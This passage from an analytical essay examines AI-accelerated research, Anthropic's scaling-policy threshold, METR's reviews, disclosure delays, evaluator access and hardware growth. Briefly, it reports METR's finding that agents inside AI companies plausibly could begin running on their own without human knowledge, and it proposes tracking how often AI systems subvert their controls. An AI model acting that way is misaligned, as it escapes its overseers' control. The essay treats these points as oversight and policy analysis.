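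Field and colleagues also asked which milestones would change people's minds. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. If Cotra is right, Anthropic may have reached that point about a year later, and outsiders could learn of it only by drawing a chain of rough inferences from a redacted report.

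### A threshold and 113 days

Anthropic has set itself a tripwire. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases the version in effect since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
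- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

What the company must then do is a separate matter from whether anyone notices in time.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was also just below 2 and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

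METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its larger assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By then, 113 days had passed.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 0 | Anthropic has the models that may have crossed the threshold |
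| 12 August | 28 | METR starts work at Anthropic |
| 12 September | 59 | Amodei calls publicly for a slowdown |
| 29 October | 106 | METR finishes its work at the company |
| 5 November | 113 | METR publishes |

At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as seven and a half months used to. In the waiting-period example, if confirming the signal took 113 days (3.7 months), the 13-month law would have just over a month to spare on the slower path. On the faster path, even the law passed years in advance had only two months to spare, so the delay would put inspectors in place 1.7 months too late despite the early preparation.

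Some of that time could not have been saved. Measuring an acceleration takes a while, and METR concluded only that a crossing was plausible in July. The public also had some information, since Amodei cited AI's growing role in building AI as a reason for his call in September.

But part of the delay came from disclosure rather than measurement. If Anthropic had published in August the sentence it put in the private version, outsiders would have known at least two months earlier that the company thought crossing the threshold was plausible. In early November, Anthropic still said in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and thought the company had already met it.

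People could disagree about whether the pace of progress has doubled because the measurement is imprecise. After about a year of data, METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If a company waits until the whole interval lies above 2, it may act long after the true pace has doubled. If it acts as soon as the interval touches 2, it will sometimes act when the pace hasn't doubled. The policy also refers to overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks. And the policy's baseline is a period before AI contributed much, while METR's runs to October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, the true acceleration since the earlier period is larger than METR's estimate of 1.9.

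Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had foreseen this kind of difficulty. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. Another thought that drawing a line too early would hold back useful work and drawing it too late would be useless. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, but nearly all favoured more transparency.

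### Indicators and the gaps in the law

An early warning would have to come from measures that change before the finished models do. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency. These measures could reveal an acceleration as it starts. To judge beforehand whether one is likely, governments would need to know how much limited compute, limited data and long training runs slow research, and how companies divide their research spending. Other proposals are to track how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their controls.

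In September, Anthropic proposed three measures of its own and published a first set of figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how compute is allocated. Oversight matters because the same share of automated work is more dangerous when nobody checks it. Compute allocation is perhaps the most useful of the three for early warning, because a company has to assign chips to its research agents before they can speed anything up. It is also fairly hard to dispute, unlike the value of a piece of research.

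In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as another signal. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that companies adopt common loss limits, crossing each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the proposal, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage, so it gives earlier notice than benchmark scores of a finished model. But it is unaffected by the later reinforcement stage, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming, so the curve would not show the change if AI mostly sped up that stage.

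Benchmarks aren't getting easier to rely on either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They tested public models, so their results would in any case lag behind what companies use internally.

Companies can choose whether to publish most of these figures. Chan and colleagues discuss existing rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They find that current mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which indicators the company must report. Rules that take effect when a model is released do not cover what the company does with it before then, and they never apply to a model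 the company does not release.

They propose standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, with the strictest duties for the companies whose AI is best at AI research. The reports would also describe how a company decides to widen internal use of a model, and any incidents involving internal systems. Standard definitions would help a great deal, because one company's 26% can't be usefully compared with another's 40% if they count different things, and a company that chooses its own definition can change it when the number becomes awkward. Until such duties exist, a legislature can demand the information case by case. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

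### Evaluators inside the companies

If governments have only reports, they must rely on what companies say about themselves, as the two versions of the August report show. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with the same kind of access as an employee, could compare what a company says with its records.

Outsiders' access to AI companies has varied a lot within a single year. In the spring, METR worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and had private information on how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale. In the autumn, METR saw much more of Anthropic's research process, including training data by stage, forecasts for a future model and internal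 analyses of the speedup. But Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

The right to publish has varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. Anthropic changed the terms for later work in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October. Six METR staff now have employee-like access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

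Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Chan and colleagues use similar models, including the inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but suggest that governments could require such access. Requiring it matters for warning time because an AI company that admits evaluators by choice can, unlike a bank, send them home when their findings become inconvenient, perhaps just when its research is moving fastest. Companies that never invited evaluators would remain unobserved.

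Permanent access would probably have saved some of the 113 days. Evaluators who already had access on 15 July wouldn't have needed four weeks to start, and they would have known the data well enough to work faster. They might also have challenged the public wording of the August report before it appeared. However, access wouldn't have solved the problem of redactions. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for hiding methods that competitors could copy, especially if copying them would speed up the whole industry, but a government may need the same evidence to decide whether to act.

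A confidential channel could serve both purposes. Evaluators would publish their conclusions and give the full evidence to officials bound to secrecy, much as bank examiners report confidentially to a regulator. Before any report arrived, the officials would need enough expertise to judge evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found hard to interpret.

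## How fast AI hardware improves and how AI could speed it up

The equations for a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but companies are adding to that stock very quickly, and AI could eventually help them add to it even faster. Hardware progress involves several quantities, some of which double four times as fast as others. People often mix these up by summarizing hardware progress in one figure or by calling all of it Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

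### Four growth rates

Most of the best figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49-fold (since 2023) | 1.7 years |
| Computation per chip | about 1.6-fold (since 2015) | 1.5 years |
| Computing power of the total stock of AI chips | about 2.5-fold (from sales since 2024) | 9 months |
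| Compute used in the largest training runs | 5-fold (since 2020) | 5.2 months |

The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown in spurts. According to Epoch AI, it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for the doubling time over the whole period is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and the average since the early 2010s is about 2.5 years. The recent rate may therefore reflect one unusually good generation of chips. Computation per dollar also depends on the seller's margin. The average dollar spent on AI chips buys less than half as much computation as a dollar Google spends on its TPU v6e, partly because most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin, while Google pays only what its manufacturers charge.

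Individual chips improve faster than computation per dollar because they also get more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. Some of this gain came from using less precise numbers, which take less work to process. With the format fixed at 16 bits per number, performance per chip has grown by 36% a year in Epoch AI's data, doubling every 2.3 years. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little left to gain this way, and growth per chip may slow towards that 36% rate.

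The figure for the total stock is less direct, because Epoch AI measures how much computing power companies sell each quarter. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. A separate comparison in Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows computing capacity growing 2.6-fold over one year, which is consistent with the figure for the stock. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year starts in 2022, so it includes the rush after ChatGPT, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold in a year. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant, and buyers may simply have been between two generations of Nvidia chips.

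By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At 2.5-fold annual growth, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. A better chip design can therefore change the whole stock within a year or two if sales keep growing at this rate.

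The capacity to run AI agents has also grown faster than raw computing power, because agents depend heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and newer hardware is much better at both. Over the year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure is more relevant for AI systems that do research.

Training compute has grown fastest because developers use more chips at once, run them for longer and buy better ones. It can't grow faster than the world's total AI compute forever. If the largest training run used 1% of that total and both trends continued, the largest run's share would double every year and reach 100% in less than seven years. The leading companies face a similar limit in their overall compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI can sustain that rate only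 by taking a larger share of the chips produced.

The size of the largest training run is also a poor guide to capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest run in Epoch AI's published figures, for Grok 4, took about five times 10^26. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms. However, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

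### Better chips, bigger budgets and short supplies

If the computing power companies buy grows 2.5-fold a year and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. Bigger budgets then account for a little over half of the growth in computing power (measured in doublings), and better chips account for the rest. This split varies a lot from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars.

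| Period | Spending | Computation per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

So in 2024 companies mostly bought more of the same, while in 2025 better chips contributed more than extra money did.

Spending can't grow 1.7-fold a year for very long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its share before the boom. At that growth rate, it would pass 10% in about four years, even without counting power stations. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, so they increasingly have to borrow or raise money from investors. But finance does not seem to be the main limit yet. Anthropic's spending on compute rose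 from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and an August case study of the company concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

For now, companies have more trouble getting parts. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculating, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins them together. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading logic dies, could in principle make more for AI by making fewer phone chips, while the suppliers of memory and packaging had almost nothing left to divert and had to expand.

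Memory supply was perhaps the tightest limit on AI hardware production in late 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory, and a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Expansion of logic production would eventually be limited too, because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

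Finished chips also need electricity, about 1,000 watts each. The energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen at about the same rate as its price, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same number of watts. Demand for power therefore rises with spending, roughly 1.7-fold a year. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

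More or better researchers would not quickly remove most of these limits. For example, chips with a much better design would still need memory, packaging and a data center with power to run them.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if faster computers sped up the research that produces faster computers. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and that computers then take over the research. After the first doubling, the same researchers run twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

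2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed in this model becomes infinite after four years. This corresponds to a power of p = 2 in the growth equation used earlier for software. Ord points out that Solomonoff used the central idea of the recent economic models, that AI supplies the research labour, decades before economists did.

The roboticist Hans Moravec refined the idea in 1999 and 2003 by separating the speed of computers, V, from the stock of knowledge, W. In a simple version, computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed (dW/dt = V), and speed rises exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W). Each doubling of speed then needs the same amount of new knowledge, and speed again becomes infinite on a definite date. But if speed were proportional to knowledge, each doubling would need twice as much new knowledge as the last.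 This would exactly cancel the benefit of faster research, and speed would grow only exponentially.

Hardware research does get harder over time, though perhaps only slowly. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research effort has historically produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, so r for hardware would be about 5. Each new doubling would then need only 15% more research than the one before, and Solomonoff's four years would become 4.7. But this estimate counts everything that goes into hardware research, including laboratories and equipment, while AI would supply only the thinking. Forethought expects r to be lower for thinking alone, but probably still above 1, which is enough for acceleration.

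A more serious problem for the model is that faster thinking doesn't speed up manufacturing. Suppose research takes only one of the first two years, and engineers spend the other adapting factories and making the chips. If computers speed up the research as Solomonoff assumed but manufacturing still takes a year, every doubling still takes more than a year.

| Doubling | Solomonoff's model | With a year of manufacturing each time |
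|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 18 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 15 months |
| 5th | 6 weeks | just under 13 months |
| 10th | a day and a half | 12 months |
| First ten together | just under 4 years | 12 years |

Ten doublings would have taken 20 years without any help from computers, so the feedback still saves eight years. But it can never more than halve the time per doubling, however capable the computers become. As with Ord's generation times, a fixed delay rules out infinite growth in a finite time.

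Physical limits also constrain Solomonoff's schedule. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with something like today's technology, and about a millionfold before they approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that an irreversible step of computation can use. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, and on Solomonoff's schedule the twentieth would take two minutes. A 100-fold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, which would take roughly 11 years at the current rate of one every 1.7 years, even without any feedback. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might eventually go beyond Landauer's limit.

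The model is therefore useless for predicting a date. It does show that a hardware explosion would require machines that speed up every slow step between an idea and a working chip, including the physical steps.

### How long each loop takes

In work for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare the software loop with the two hardware loops on this point, and the table gives their rough estimates. Each percentage is the chance that progress keeps accelerating once AI has fully automated the work, assuming no regulation or conflict interferes.

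| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | about 5 on Earth |

The slowest loop has the best odds because building more of something runs into fewer diminishing returns than inventing something better. If robots can build all the machinery that chip production needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build about twice as much. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though in the past new methods have more than made up for such shortages.

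Within the chip technology loop, some improvements lead to better chips much sooner than others. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but improved ASML machines have to be built and installed in a factory before they can make better chips. Discoveries in basic materials science can take even longer to have an effect. AI would therefore probably speed up chip design well before it sped up equipment or materials, and the early gains might come in months rather than years.

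Software still has a clear lead over hardware. An AI company can study its own staff, generate its own training data and test ideas entirely on computers. Some improvements to a finished model take only days. Chip researchers mostly work at other companies, pass on much of their skill in person without writing it down, and need physical equipment for their experiments. Automating factory work would also require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most of AI. Even if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, it could complete several rounds of software improvement before the first new chips arrived.

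The software loop could start first, but the chip production loop could probably run longest. The estimated twelve orders of magnitude of software progress are 40 doublings, which would take ten years at three months each, and less if progress accelerated. Five orders of magnitude of growth in chip production are about 17 doublings. If each took two years because companies had to build new factories, the production loop would run for more than 30 years. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude, for a total of 14, more than for software.

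These estimates of the room for improvement are very uncertain, especially for software. Training the first AI at the level of top human experts might take 10^29 operations, and a person's brain performs roughly 10^24 while learning. That gap accounts for about five of the 12 orders of magnitude estimated for software. The other seven are a guess about how far software could improve beyond the brain.

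The delays could also shrink. In what Forethought calls a rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to build chip factories, so the hardware loops start quickly. In a bumpy scenario, software stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress has to wait for slow industrial expansion. Forethought argues that hardware could in principle multiply quickly because fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number in days. It concedes that a fly's brain can't run any software the way a chip can, and that flexible computing power might take longer to make. Companies currently need about two years just to build a large data center and fill it with finished chips, so an AI would have to change construction a great deal before chip production could double in days.

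## Whether better hardware shortens the warning

Once a software intelligence explosion has begun, new chips would probably come too late to matter much. The world's AI computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it would grow by only about 58% during an explosion that lasted six months. But the chips that companies already have at the start could matter a great deal, because they limit how many AI researchers can start work at once, how many organisations could do the same, and how quickly anyone can test a new idea.

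### Copies on the first day

Suppose that chips are good enough to run an AI system that does research as well as people do, but nobody has worked out the software. Meanwhile, factories keep making more and better chips. By the time somebody works out the software, the world has far more hardware than one such system needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. The developer can copy the system onto every chip it controls, and a new workforce starts work all at once.

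Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge had all argued, in some form, that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would follow within about two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from this argument and considered what would happen if the software took longer. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one, according to Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). An AI system that arrived early would need some of the most expensive computers of its day, so few copies could run and progress would often have to wait for more chips, whereas one that arrived late could run in huge numbers immediately.

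If the stock of chips doubles every year and the software arrives five years late, 32 times as many copies can run on the first day as could have run five years earlier. At the actual growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, 98 times as many can run. A developer with a fixed budget benefits only from the improvement in computation per dollar, which over five years allows about seven times as many copies.

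However, if λ, the exponent for adding researchers, is 0.6, then 32 times as many researchers make progress only eight times as fast. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argues that limits on dividing up the work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. A developer might do better to use the spare hardware to run each one faster. Salamon (2011), of the institute that later became MIRI, pointed out that if software is the bottleneck, there may already be enough hardware to run the first AI systems at far more than human speed. A researcher who thinks 32 times as fast does a month's work in a day, without having to coordinate with anyone. But a language model writes text one piece at a time, so extra chips speed up a single copy only to a point.

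Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why fast hardware progress would make an overhang more likely. When a new generation of computers arrives every year or two, programmers have little time to explore what each generation can do. They are therefore more likely to find the right approach late, on machines much better than the weakest that could run it. This assumes that researchers leave a lot of hardware under-explored, which was reasonable in 2014, when AI research used very little of the world's computing power, but fits today's companies less well.

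### How much spare hardware remains

Leading companies now use new chips almost as soon as they can get them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the total. The rest went to smaller AI companies, social media recommendation systems, and uses such as image generation and biology.

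If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip in the world, it could therefore have run about seven to ten times as many copies as on its own chips. That is a large gain, but much smaller than 98-fold, and no company could take over its competitors' chips in a day. The possible gain is also shrinking as the leading companies' share of the world's compute grows. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years.

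Chips already in use can also be part of an overhang, because a company can move them from training or serving customers to running AI researchers. This is how Chan and colleagues arrive at millions of copies for a single company. The company would mainly lose revenue and delay training, which it might gladly accept if it expected an intelligence explosion.

The first AI system that can replace a researcher may be too expensive to run in many copies. Language models have improved partly because companies spend more on running them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. When they held that cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, rose only about half as fast. OpenAI spent about $3,000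 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. At prices like that, few copies could run on the first day even with plenty of chips, and the start would be soft in Sandberg's sense.

A soft takeoff might not stay soft for long, because AI gets cheaper to run so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that paid for 1,000 copies in January would pay for nearly 9,000 in July and 75,000 the next January. One year of falling prices would add more copies than doubling the number of chips every year for five years, which would give only a 32-fold increase.

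The company that owns the model would gain less than this fall in price suggests, because part of the fall comes from competition removing the premium that developers charge at first, and a company doesn't pay that premium to use its own model. Even so, the period when the first version is expensive could be the most useful warning that today's hardware allows. It might last less than a year, while the law in the waiting-period example took 13 months.

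### Cheaper AI in more hands

Falling costs also change how many people and organisations a government has to regulate. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes about 2.7 years. If only hardware improved, at its current rate of 1.49-fold per dollar each year, the same fall would take about 17 years.

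Gundlach and colleagues help explain the gap. They collected benchmark prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found a smaller total fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To separate its causes, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. After dividing by the improvement in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

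| What falls or improves | Rate per year | Time to a thousandfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost, according to Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Running cost, according to Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Algorithms alone | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Hardware alone | 1.49-fold | 17 years |

Algorithms and hardware together account for a fall in price of about 4.5-fold a year. Competition explains some of the difference between that and 13-fold, and the two teams also used different benchmarks and periods. The breakdown by cause comes from the lower estimate, so it doesn't fully explain the 13-fold figure. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, adds that investors cover large losses at AI companies, which lets the companies charge less than their costs. But hardware is clearly the smaller part of the fall in either case.

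Rates also vary widely around the average. In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. Two years after someone first reaches a level of performance, its cost falls only 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. So the newest capabilities, which governments are likely to worry about most, get cheaper fastest. If the rate declines steadily over the first two years and then levels off, a thousandfold fall takes about 2.7 years, the same as at the average rate, but the first tenfold fall takes seven months instead of eleven.

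All these figures measure the cost of running a trained model, not the cost of training one. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, a lower running cost brings it more customers, but it can still monitor or refuse them, and a government can regulate that one company. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run it without permission.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the most advanced models on several measures of performance. If that gap holds, and the first signal is a new model at a leading company, people could run a comparable model at home before a law that takes 13 months came into force. Someone with a home computer could use the model for cyberattacks, and a rule that covered only five companies would not apply to them.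 They could not start an intelligence explosion, because that takes a great many copies and experiments.

The compute needed for training matters more for building such a model. Ho and colleagues estimated from 2012 to 2023 data that the compute needed to reach a given capability in the first stage of training fell about 3-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold. The higher figure applies to matching a capability that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from several-fold to perhaps more than 10-fold a year, and warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

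Where the rate falls in this range makes a large practical difference. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. A few companies and governments can afford that, while thousands of organisations could afford $4 million. If better methods alone cut the cost 3-fold a year, it would fall to $4 million in five years. At 16-fold a year it would take two years, and at 60-fold about 16 months. An agreement among a handful of developers might therefore cover nearly everyone who matters for five years, or it might be out of date soon after they signed it.

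### When chips set the pace

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how heavily research depends on chips for experiments. In the formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is what a company has for research and development. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and making progress ten times as fast would take about 66 times as much labour. If the company's research compute had first grown 2.5-fold, 31 times as much labour would be enough.

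Tadepalli applies this to METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute as well. If Anthropic increased their compute in proportion to their productivity, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, which is the weak point of the argument. Still, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that doesn't rule out more compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would have slowed Anthropic noticeably.

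Researchers agree less about whether software progress would fade if the stock of chips stopped growing, since many past gains depended on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this dependence would slow progress only slightly. In his invented example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone comparing models from ten years apart would credit the whole fourfold gain to better algorithms, although most of it depends on the larger run. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare methods every few months. At recent growth rates, their largest runs grow only about 1.5-fold in three months, so their figures would contain little of this error if he is right. He asks companies to publish the data that would test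 his guess.

When companies do need more hardware, they have to build data centres that outsiders can see. A gigawatt data centre takes nearly twice as long to build as the 13 months the law takes to come into force. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. An official who follows such projects can already estimate how large the biggest sites will be in early 2028, without help from the companies' research staff.

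However, outsiders can learn little from a building site about how a company will use the chips. The same data center can serve customers, train a model or run a million AI researchers. Companies can also obtain more compute without building anything, which gives outsiders who watch construction no warning. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, plus part of Colossus 2. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a little over a million H100s at the end of 2025, so this one contract may have added more than a quarter to that total.

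### From Davidson's model to Kaplan's account

In 2023, the best-known forecast of how fast AI would improve was *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which Davidson wrote while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Hardware is central to his model, in which AI becomes more capable as developers use more training compute and better algorithms. AI then takes over more of the economy's work, including research on chips and software, which speeds up the next improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his central forecast is that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.

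The effect of hardware on a forecast like this depends on its share of the growth in effective compute. Suppose the step from 20% to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, ignoring the feedback from AI to research.

| Assumed growth per year | Time for the step | Time if training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 3.4 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute 1.5-fold, algorithms 10-fold | 3.4 years | 4 years |

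Effective compute grows 15-fold a year in both rows, so an outsider who saw only the results could not tell the two cases apart. But a hardware freeze would add five years in one case and about seven months in the other.

Recent evidence points towards the lower row. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. McCandlish's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models came from small training runs fits this account. The figure of 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so Anthropic did not simply move the compute to a later stage of training.

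Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that models can become much more capable without better results from the first stage of training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well after that stage, with losses of about 0.902 to 0.904. On Anthropic's capability index they scored 127, 142.5 and 149, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The best score on Epoch AI's version of the index rises by about 14 points a year, so the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. But o1 and o3 had extra training and reason at length before they answer, both of which take compute, so the comparison does not rule out a contribution from hardware.

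Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may run thousands of experiments to find a method that lets its final training run use little compute. The table leaves out those experiments. A freeze that also covered them would slow algorithmic progress and add more than seven months. Officials who watch only the largest training runs could miss an acceleration that began with experiments on ordinary numbers of chips.

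### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a pause because they think hardware would accumulate during it. If governments banned the training of stronger models for several years while factories kept making chips, companies could use all the new chips at once when the ban ended, and AI would improve in one large jump with little warning. OpenAI used similar reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where it favoured developing advanced AI sooner, partly because less unused hardware would have accumulated and AI would therefore improve more gradually.

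The size of the jump depends on what the ban leaves alone. The following figures are for a ban of two years.

| What happens to chips | Growth in chips | Growth in effective compute if algorithms still improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.3-fold | 56-fold |
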